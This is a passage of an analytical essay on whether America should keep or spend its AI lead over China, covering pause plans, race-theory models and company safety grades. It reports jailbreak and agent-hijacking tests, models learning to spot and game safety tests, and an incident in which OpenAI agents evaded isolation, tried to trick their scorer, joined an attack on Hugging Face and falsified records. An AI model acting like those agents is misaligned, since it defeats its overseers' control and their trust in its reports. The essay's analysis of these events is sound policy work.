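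Amodei also wants a lead for a reason that concerns companies more than countries. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which a careful company raises its competitors' standards. For instance, when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice. This works best when the careful company is ahead, though it also works from behind, and he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the "top" that Anthropic is racing towards is still "woefully inadequate" and so does not justify the extra speed. But he agrees with Amodei that America is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

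### When to cancel the race

A country that cares only about its own position can have good reason to stop, provided its rival stops too. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) imagine a 10-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should probably run if the opponent has all 10 miles to go. If the two start level and can agree to cancel the race, they should.

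A little algebra shows why the lead matters so much. Let winning be worth V, let losing cost L, and let cancelling leave both runners at zero. A runner whose chance of winning is p should run only if p × V is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means

p > L ÷ (V + L)

If being dominated is three times as bad as dominating is good, a country needs better than a 75% chance of winning for racing to be worth the risk. A country with a huge lead may have that chance, but two evenly matched countries cannot both have it.

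Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that AI is not like a footrace, because it has no fixed end and a larger lead may bring disproportionately larger rewards. A country whose AI was 5% better might gain an extra 5% of world output, while one whose AI was 10% better might gain 20%. They accept that such a race has "momentum", which would give a country already ahead reason to race harder. When countries are level, though, each step forward brings the smallest gain, and the rival can match it.

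They propose cancelling the race through a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, not by halting AI. The laboratory would give both countries the most powerful systems at the same time. The same reasoning would support a mutual halt, since that also spares each side the risk of losing. It does not support stopping alone, because they write that a runner who can only win or lose should "run like mad".

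The footrace gives a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that a large lead is the best position for a deal. A country far ahead has the least reason to offer to cancel the race, and would rather offer an agreement that preserves its lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that America should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. America's lead of several months also falls between the two starting positions, and Goldstein and Salib do not say how small a lead must be before cancelling becomes the better choice.

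Concern about who leads can also favour a slowdown that China has not agreed to. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) judges pacing by its effect on American national security and finds the risk acceptable, because America's larger advantage is in compute, which it would keep while research slowed.

### From a better model to domination

Amodei writes in his first essay that even if Chinese AI projects avoid losing control of their systems, they will be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard, who agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, finds this claim "more asserted than demonstrated".

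A country whose AI scores higher on tests still has to design drones, obtain the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and get the finished drones to the front. Before accepting that a lead means domination, Bauschard would want to know whether it helps attack or defence, works reliably outside tests, beats the other side's countermeasures and will survive the next model release. Bauschard would count it as a serious advantage if China could use AI to attack American weapons and infrastructure, and American systems could not detect the attacks, counter them or recover.

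Bauschard also accuses Amodei of a contradiction, because the essay warns that AI may escape human control and then treats Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. This seems unfair, since Amodei claims that Chinese projects risk losing control of their systems but gain military power if they keep it.

The missing steps are harder to fill in, though Anthropic's paper fills in a few. The Chinese army already buys commercial models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic thinks a government could deploy a new AI capability within weeks. That is plausible for hacking, which needs little besides software and computers, but much less so for drones the army does not already have. Anthropic also does not estimate how many months' lead in models would outweigh a rival's advantage in manufacturing.

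Bauschard's objection most weakens the arguments about coercion and deterrence, since both depend on a better model becoming a military advantage. The argument about slack depends on much less, because a leader could use a few months' lead to test its systems properly even if that lead would never win it a war.

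## The case for spending a lead on safety

A lead reduces the risk of losing control only if the leader uses it to slow down. A country that is six months ahead but still crosses the danger threshold at full speed runs much the same risk as one that is a day ahead. Some people therefore hold a position between the absolute and relative views. They mainly want to avoid a catastrophe, whoever might cause it, but they still care who is in front because only the leading country can delay the first crossing of the threshold by slowing down.

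On this view, a lead is valuable because it gives the leader time for testing, repairs, research or negotiation. Any part of the lead left unused when the leader crosses the threshold has not made the crossing safer, though it may still bring the influence that holders of the relative view want. Ideally, the leader would use nearly all of its lead before crossing, keeping only a margin in case it had misjudged its rival's progress.

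AI Futures Project doubts that a leader would choose to spend its lead on safety. It expects the winner of a race to have only a small lead and not to slow down alone. If that is right, a longer lead makes little difference to safety unless a law or an agreement requires the leader to spend it that way.

### Pause, negotiate, then go slowly

In line with this thinking, Lifland advised in December 2026 pausing at once, seeking a deal with China, and resuming only if that fails, as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland writes that the overall goal should be to prevent anyone from building AI that threatens humanity's existence until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. Lifland would give up America's lead to China only if China agreed to slow down. This is consistent if the lead is only a means of delaying the first arrival of such AI.

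The meaning of "without losing" is less clear. In the invented timeline, a leader that must never fall behind has to resume in month 12. If it only has to cross the threshold first, it could wait until nearly month 16, do its remaining 10 months of work and cross just before the holdout does in month 26. The second policy allows almost four more months of pause, but the leader would be behind the holdout for part of the time, and a small error in its forecast would make it finish second.

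If talks fail, Lifland would also try to slow China down. The plan for this in *AI 2040* involves sabotage, which has its own dangers.

### What the plans in AI 2040 do with the lead

In *AI 2040*, the United States chooses among five plans in 2029. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for clients of the Japanese consultancy Timewell, describes the plans and gives *AI 2040*'s estimates of how each would go.

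Under Plan D (the race), America keeps its lead and spends almost none of it on safety. Companies develop AI at nearly full speed and devote as little as 1% of their resources to safety work.

Under Plan C, the leading company gives up some of its lead by reluctantly pausing when AI is about to take over all of its research. Competitors catch up and China narrows the gap, and the companies tell the president that they can spend 20% of their compute on safety research and still move comfortably faster than China. According to the paper, a few months is too little for safety teams that are small, rushed and too optimistic about their own work. A variant, C+, adds domestic regulation that slows the companies for at least two months, while measures such as export controls hold China back.

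Under Plan B, the United States would sabotage Chinese AI projects to lengthen its lead, then spend that lead on slowing down for safety. It might use only cyberattacks and supply-chain interference, or it might also attack physically. The authors see a high risk of war and fear that a government would carry out the sabotage but skip the slowdown.

The recommended option, Plan A, is to trade the lead away. The United States and China declare their chips, pause training and inspect each other's data centres. When research resumes, it is public, and dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the frontier. The United States still has an advantage in compute, with 35% of the world's total to China's 20%. AI reaches the level of the best human experts in 2035, and development then stops again for safety work until 2040.

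China might accept such a deal because it is behind. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, points out in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that an enforced tie would favour the country that is losing. America would therefore give up its lead in exchange for China's cooperation, whereas in Anthropic's plan it would negotiate from its lead and keep it.

Plan S is a shutdown in both countries, so it hardly matters who was ahead. Existing models stay in use, but governments ban research into better algorithms, and progress slows to a tenth of its earlier speed or less. The authors think Plan S might be better than Plan A, but they expect even a good version to collapse within a decade or so. The race would then restart with less safety work done, because researchers would have had only the old models to study.

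A reader of *AI 2040* on the forum LessWrong suggested dismantling the factories that make the chips, so that a country that broke the deal would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild them. Someone from AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain more power if nobody else had many.

Lifland compared the plans in a supplement to the scenario, assuming the United States tries each plan starting in early 2029. This table gives the time from AI that can do all coding to AI that could take over the world.

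| Plan | What happens to the lead | Time | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Authors' odds that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Kept, mostly unspent | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
| C | Leading company spends some | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| C+ | Spent under domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| B | Lengthened by sabotage, then spent | About 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
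| A | Traded for a verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |

### How much safety a year buys

These figures do not show how much an extra year alone reduces the risk of a takeover. From Plan D to Plan C, the chance of avoiding a takeover rises by 15 percentage points, although development takes only about a month longer. Most of that gain must come from having a leading company that takes safety seriously. From Plan C to Plan A, the chance rises by 32 points over about five extra years, or roughly six and a half points a year. This rate still overstates the effect of time alone, because Plan A also makes research public and lets countries check on each other.

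More safety work also seems to bring diminishing returns. According to Hamamoto, Lifland expects safety researchers to do a combined 200 years of work under Plan D and a million years under Plan A. That is 5,000 times as much work, yet the risk of takeover falls only from 75% to 28%.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by the time they leave for safety work and the political will they need. Strong international cooperation would allow about 10 years. A US government that secured a lead for this purpose could provide one to three years, and a leading company could provide two to nine months by using its own lead. If only a small team inside a company cared, that team would have almost no extra time and little compute. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in the best case and at 75% in Plan E, in which hardly anyone makes an effort. But Greenblatt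 thought most work should go into improving the plans with months of lead or less, in which company staff and leaders matter most.

Greenblatt later co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others, and the six disagree widely about the risk. Greenblatt puts the chance of a takeover at about 20% under Plan C and 45% under Plan D. Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at about 70% under Plan C, as does Thomas Larsen, and at 90% under Plan D. So although Kokotajlo is far more pessimistic than Greenblatt, both seem to think that spending a small lead lowers the risk by 20 to 25 points. The comparison is rough because the two sets of estimates rest on different assumptions.

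AI Futures Project gave a more hopeful illustration in August 2026. It supposed that AI would take a year and a half at full speed to go from doing all coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of a takeover. Good regulation might reduce that chance to around 40% while America stayed ahead of China. This reduction is much larger than the table implies for one extra year, and it depends on outside assessors judging the risk correctly.

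These numbers are all personal guesses. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. The order of the estimates is more useful than their size. Everyone who gave them thinks some months of care are worth having and several years are worth much more.

Modest measures would not add many months either. Lifland modelled the waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes. If it applied to every improved model from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

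### Spending research time and keeping the chips

A leader might be able to spend one kind of lead and keep another. That is why Parrack thinks America can accept pacing, which would use up some of its few months' lead in research but leave its nine-to-one advantage in compute intact. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), puts the compute ratio at roughly seven to one, which would weaken Parrack's argument only a little.

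Compute also makes research faster, and increasingly so as AI does more of the work, because more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Research does not divide perfectly among many workers, so the lab would go only about 1.9 times as fast with equally good AI. That is close to the square root of 3.5, which suggests a rule of thumb:

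speed ratio ≈ √(compute ratio)

By this rule, an American lab whose AI was no better than its Chinese rival's could match the rival's speed with about 29% of its compute and use the other 71% for safety, security and customers. If it instead put 57% into research, twice what the Chinese lab has, it would progress about 1.4 times as fast and slowly pull ahead. Parrack suggests either course.

Even if the two countries' models stayed equally good, America could run about nine times as many copies as China in its economy or its armed forces. Parrack imagines several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. If China put half its compute into research and America matched that amount, America would have about 17 times as much left for other uses (8.5 against 0.5, in units of China's total compute). The ratio would be somewhat lower if several American companies each matched China's research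 compute.

Parrack adds that pacing might not slow a company down at all. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have avoided some of these delays. That is possible, but these setbacks do not show that a slower company would have finished sooner.

The argument supports pacing better than it supports a pause. A lab that has stopped its research gets no speed from its chips. During a halt, a large stock of compute is more like insurance, since it would help the leader recover if the halt went on too long.

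Parrack considers three ways in which the advantage could fail.

China might pool its compute when America cannot. If four Chinese labs of the size Parrack has in mind joined forces, they would have slightly more compute than one leading American lab. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one lab. When it was written, the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips. It judged that China could match those runs and perhaps keep up as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000 chips, but it expected a single frontier model to need millions by 2030. Pooling could therefore erase America's advantage in research for a time, but not its advantage in running AI. Chips China moved into one research project also could not serve its economy and army.

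Export controls might also fail while America slows down. This would do more lasting damage, because Parrack's whole case depends on the ratio of chips. But if the American lead in compute is several years, China could not buy and install enough chips to close it during a pause of a few months. A long pause would be riskier, so a government that plans one has more reason to enforce the controls.

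The last possibility is that America misjudges its position and China pulls ahead. Compute would then help America catch up, if that is still possible.

*America First*, an essay from the summer of 2026, offers a different reason to think America can slow down without losing its place. If Chinese companies progress largely by learning from American models, slowing American development slows everyone, without a treaty. The essay cites the Chinese model Kimi K3 as an example of this borrowing, but acknowledges that Chinese labs have also invented techniques that American labs now use. It calls its argument speculation and proposes testing it by measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from public American ones.

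*America First* also suggests that companies could delay releases while continuing development internally. That might preserve the lead, but it would do little to prevent a loss of control. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, had escaped from a test inside the company.

### A lead that a rival can steal

All of this assumes that the leader still has its lead when it wants to spend it. Parrack, citing work by RAND, says that AI companies are not on course to protect themselves against a state and would probably need help. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes how the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. A state's hackers can presumably do more than a start-up.

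The most damaging theft would be of an AI that can do research better than people. Harjas argues that it would leave the American companies with no lead to spend on safety just when they most needed one. In the invented timeline, suppose the holdout steals the leader's best model in month 0. The holdout catches up at once and crosses the threshold in month 14 instead of month 26. The leader could cross in month 10, so it now has at most four months to spend on safety instead of 16.

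Harjas thinks it makes no sense to let American companies push the frontier before they are secure. Someone who cares only about staying ahead of China could therefore support a pause, as long as the companies used it to improve their security. Parrack also counts time to secure the labs as a benefit of pacing.

The risk of theft also affects when to pause. AI Futures Project normally prefers to slow down late, partly because better AI systems can help with safety research. But it acknowledges that weak security may be a reason to spend more time at lower levels of capability, where rivals have less to steal.

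### Too short to be enough, too precious to lose

People who hold the absolute view can object that the lead is far too short. A year is a small part of the roughly six years Lifland estimates for Plan A, and Plan A still leaves a 28% chance of a takeover. Those who want to spend the lead on safety mostly agree. Larsen and Dean call the year their compute cap would gain "most likely insufficient to prevent AI takeover", and want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or Plan S.

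Preparing a monitored agreement with China is a more realistic use of a year than solving alignment. Alexander says the equipment for monitoring data centres under Plan A would take one or two years to get ready. America's lead might just be long enough for that if China agreed early and the preparations had already begun. If China did not agree, the lead would allow time for some safety research and probably not much else.

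Nate Soares of MIRI is more pessimistic about the research. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he says people who work on alignment with AI's help will probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the main value of attempting Plan A is the evidence it might produce, which could persuade world leaders to switch to Plan S. If he is right, whoever is in the lead should spend the time on stopping and negotiating, and should not count on slightly stronger models to solve the problem.

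A slowdown can also make a later race worse. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if a deal to slow down collapsed, the race that followed would be much faster than if nobody had made one, because the world would have kept building up its compute in the meantime. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race already was. A race that was 99% likely to kill everyone can hardly get worse, but one with a 10% risk could become far more dangerous if it sped up. *AI 2040*'s remedy is for America to build its new data centres in Mongolia and China to build its own in Canada, so that each could lose them if the deal broke down. A leader that paused alone but kept installing chips would create a smaller version of the same problem, without this remedy.

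Those who focus on relative lead object that a country that spends its lead may never get it back. *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026), a Washington Post column, quotes Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, on this point. If the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles, America could build more. But AI helps build better AI, so a country that falls behind may face a rival that improves faster than it can.

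This has not happened so far. American models are ahead, but Chinese companies have stayed within months of them. If America paused too long and resumed three months behind, but progressed 1.9 times as fast as China (Parrack's figure), it would gain 0.9 months on China every month and catch up in a little over three months.

That calculation assumes that weaker AI does not slow America's research, which becomes less plausible as AI does more of the research. In the *AI 2040* race, AI raises the speed of research to 5 times today's level in early 2030 and 25 times by the middle of that year. A country a few months behind at that stage would work at a fifth of its rival's speed. Even if extra chips made it 1.9 times as fast, it would still work at less than half its rival's speed and fall further behind. Brose's warning is therefore weak when applied to a pause now but strong when applied to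 one shortly before the threshold, when AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable.

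## Whether the leader's identity changes the risk of losing control

Someone who mainly fears a loss of control can still care who crosses the danger threshold first, if some developers would cross it more carefully than others. Developers in one country might have better safety practices than those in another. Alternatively, being well ahead might make any developer more careful, and nationality might matter little.

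How a pause affects the risk depends on why developers might be careless. If Chinese developers are careless by habit, a pause that lets one of them reach advanced AI first adds risk even if it has no close rival. If developers are careless because the race is close, the risk rises when the holdout catches up and both sides hurry.

### How the companies score

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside reviewers, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, graded nine companies on evidence available by 3 June. They had 37 indicators in six domains and could weight them as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). These are the overall scores and the grades in three of the domains:

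| Company | Country | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | B− | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | C− | D− | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D− | C− | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D− | F |
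| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The five American companies' grades average 1.78 and the three Chinese companies' average 0.74. The gap is about one point, up from 0.8 in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and one of the reviewers, David Krueger, campaigns for one. Their support for a pause might make the grades harsh, but it is no obvious reason to favour either country.

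Much of the gap is in what the companies have published. All five American companies, but none of the three Chinese ones, have published a safety framework, which sets out the dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The grades for current harms depend more on how models do in safety tests and on what has gone wrong in use. On these grades, Z.ai and Alibaba are only one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and ahead of Meta and xAI.

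The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't easily tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. It also can't check what companies tell it or see what they spend on security. Alibaba and DeepSeek, like xAI and Mistral, did not answer its survey, and answering is one of the indicators.

The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The firm found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results published by launch day. The companies may have run tests privately, and the article gives no matching count for American models.

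Law probably explains part of the difference in published frameworks. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that are in force or soon will be, and American companies expanded their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. In September, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

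China has binding national laws and local regulations as well as voluntary standards. The index attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to this regulatory environment rather than to the companies' own leadership, and calls leaving everything to the government "complete passivity". That criticism is fair, but the companies' reliance on the government also means that their practices could change quickly if Beijing became more worried.

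Some people in China are already working on these risks. Concordia AI, a safety group in Beijing, briefed OpenAI's staff in San Francisco in October (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*).

### What tests of Chinese models show

Testers can examine a model without relying on what its developer publishes. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI for the US government, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It used publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's models gave detailed help with phishing, malware and other forbidden tasks in 95 to 100% of tests, compared with 5 to 12% for the American models. NIST, the standards agency that is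 CAISI's parent, also reported that DeepSeek's models were far more vulnerable to *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads.

GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model that Z.ai released in June, did much better in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of the public hijacking attacks worked on it. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without any malicious framing, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

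In July, British and American government testers found that the safeguards of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, so the results do not show how much more often those models would have refused with all their safeguards on.

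The comparison with GLM-5.2 is also uneven. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, without any extra filters that Z.ai may use, while the American models had their filters on. But Z.ai publishes the model's weights, so anyone who downloads it can run it without those filters and also remove its built-in safeguards.

These tests mostly measure how easily people can misuse a model, not whether its makers can control it. A model could refuse every request for malware and still pursue goals that nobody gave it.

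Tests of a model's behaviour have become harder to trust in both countries. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never noticing that they were being tested to noticing nearly as often as American ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, though the same could be true of any model that recognises a test.

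The grades for existential safety are the most relevant to control above the danger threshold, and no company got more than a D+. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three companies, which scored higher mainly for their research and their support for outside researchers. If nobody can control such a system, the difference between a D+ and an F may not matter much once someone builds it. Better practice could still help a developer notice the danger beforehand, but this would be useful only if the developer was then willing to stop.

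### Why a close race is dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how many precautions a team would give up to win. In their model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins.

The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between them. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the losing team as a disaster.

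Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its chance of success is then also just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). So it has no reason to overtake as long as

s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. Any more caution would tempt the second team to overtake, and any less would add needless risk. With e at 1, a lead of 0.6 gives a 40% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.3 gives 70%. If the two teams are level, neither takes any precautions.

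This supports the argument that a lead gives a country slack, and it counts against a pause that ends with two rivals level. But the danger also depends on how much each side minds losing (e). With e at 0.5, a lead of 0.6 is already enough for complete safety. If both governments thought it made no difference who won, e would be 0 and neither would have a reason to cut precautions, however close the race. Rendall and colleagues fear that officials who find falling behind unacceptable will accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

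Knowing more about a rival can also raise the risk. Suppose two teams are bitter rivals (e = 1), and the range of possible capability is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. By Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, the chance of disaster is zero if the teams know neither capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, a reckless winner is likely whenever the teams are close.

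### When a lead protects

The team with the higher score always wins in that model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. If a state is ahead by d after paying for its precautions, its chance of winning is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × d))

Here m is the *decisiveness* of the race. If d is 0.2, the state ahead has a 55% chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88% chance when m is 10. Cutting corners helps a state little in the first case and a lot in the second, so more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to become more decisive as the technology gets closer and the way to build it becomes clearer. For example, physicists published openly on nuclear fission while nobody knew how much uranium a bomb would need, but governments put speed first once they were confident of success.

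Whether openness makes a race safer also depends on how decisive the race is. In a less decisive race it does, because a state that learns it is far behind has little reason to gamble. In the late 1950s the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and it built its own in a hurry. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. In a highly decisive race, openness is more dangerous than secrecy, because two states that learn they are close will both cut corners.

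Secrecy has drawbacks even then. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competition between AI companies. In the model, a firm has more to gain from breaking an agreement to slow down if it can keep its newest systems internal for longer, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

A lead makes these races safer only if precautions work, the leader knows it is ahead, and the leader cares enough about a disaster to use the extra time for precautions. In the models, a fully careful team always builds a safe AI. In the basic versions, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness add to the danger, both sides take fewer precautions, because each benefits less from its own.

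A larger lead can increase the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a wide gap is safer than a narrow one when enmity is low but more dangerous when it is high. A country that dreads losing and can win only by skimping on safety has a strong reason to do so. In that case, a holdout that caught up with the leader could become more careful.

They also assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, because democracies take more care to limit casualties in war. If so, a democracy would still take fewer precautions when competing with an autocracy than when competing with another democracy. This is a reason to want the democracy well ahead, but the assumption comes from research on war, and nobody has shown that it holds for AI companies.

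### The race inside the leading country

The models of rival states treat a country as one team. The United States has several companies near the frontier, and being ahead of China does not put any of them ahead of the others. Gan models three such companies. Each chooses how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable, and the danger at any moment is

(danger of having the AI + danger of advancing it) × exp(−S)

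where S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the usual rate adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. A slower company therefore knows more by the time it reaches each dangerous stage, though it also spends longer there.

For the race between the three companies, Gan borrows AI Futures Project's example of 18 months from automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule holding all three to the pace that is best for them jointly would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Requiring each company to spend a quarter of its compute on safety while they kept racing would cut it only to 54%. A company that slowed down alone would reduce the risk much less than the common rule would, because its rivals would slow down only part of the way.

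Gan set the strength of competition to make the companies race as hard as the example required, so the results illustrate how competition could matter but do not measure how much it does.

The common rule adds 51 months, but AI Futures Project thinks China would need only about a year to catch up with an America that had stopped. A domestic rule would let the United States use its lead for safety, but if China held out, that lead would run out long before the companies had gained most of the 51 months.

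### What companies did in 2026

In 2026 American companies were months ahead of China, so they had some time to spend on safety. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause alone if their models came close to a dangerous level. Some of the new promises depend on what competitors do. Anthropic, for instance, replaced a commitment to pause with a promise to consider pausing.

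OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the same month the index came out. The index's reviewers had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, although outsiders had finished testing its model only after a period of broad use inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company never meant to release.

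Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI and took no payment. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

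OpenAI had accidentally given many of these agents impossible tasks, and the agents were looking for ways to trick the program that scored them. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, some also falsified parts of the record of their actions on a small scale.

The investigation mostly covered one week and left out earlier incidents during training and a break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the account, though the investigators say they noted any omission important to their conclusions. The incident fell well short of a lasting loss of control, but it shows that a company in the leading country can be near the top of a safety ranking and still supervise its most advanced models badly.

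The Hugging Face incident is weak evidence about whether Chinese companies do better or worse, because a Chinese company might have had a similar incident without disclosing it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of other cases across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic had reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat. In October Anthropic published another report of unintended actions by its models.

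Companies gave up some time and money. OpenAI paused training after the attack and later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release. Cancelling a release costs a company sales, but it slows its research only if the company also stops using the model internally.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. In November the company committed to trying a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to help build the next. It also delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. Lifland gives these median estimates of how far such measures would push back later milestones:

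| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI takes over its own development | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every improved model from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay gains only the two or three days mentioned earlier. Lifland describes the figures for the longer wait as highly uncertain.

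AI Futures Project thinks America leads by four to eight months, so even a four-week wait would take up less than a quarter of that lead. A wait at Anthropic delays the first arrival only if no other company gets there sooner. The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants in law would apply to every American frontier company, so none of them would fall behind another by complying.

### Country, company or closeness

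There is some limited evidence of a difference between countries. American companies publish more, and their models have usually been harder to misuse. But the best and worst American companies in the index are two points apart, twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages, and Z.ai and Alibaba both score higher than xAI. Knowing which company was about to cross the threshold would therefore be more useful than knowing its country, though even the best company has no proven way to control what it would have built.

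The closeness of the race probably matters too. The models support this, at least for a leader whose precautions work, and so do the companies' revised promises, since some companies say in effect that they will be less careful if their competitors are. No frontier developer has had a long, secure lead, so nobody has seen whether such a company would slow down, and AI Futures Project doubts that it would.

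A national pause would stop the American companies from racing one another, which a voluntary delay by one company cannot do. Chinese companies could keep racing among themselves during the pause. If the American companies then restarted at full speed once China had caught up, the pause would have led to the close race that Armstrong and colleagues warn about. Limiting their speed after the restart would reduce that danger among American companies, but China could pull ahead if its companies did not also accept a limit.

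## Whether a lead brings lasting power or deterrence

Even if the leader would be no more careful than the holdout, the leader's government might still want to stay ahead because it expects better AI to bring power. It would then see each month of a pause as giving up power.

The term *decisive strategic advantage*, which Katzke and Futerman use, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 set the bar at complete world domination. That is far more than being ahead. People who want to keep a lead often run together two claims:

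- A lead of some months in AI below the danger threshold gives a country power it can use now.
- A country that builds AI above the threshold and keeps control of it can dominate the others for good.

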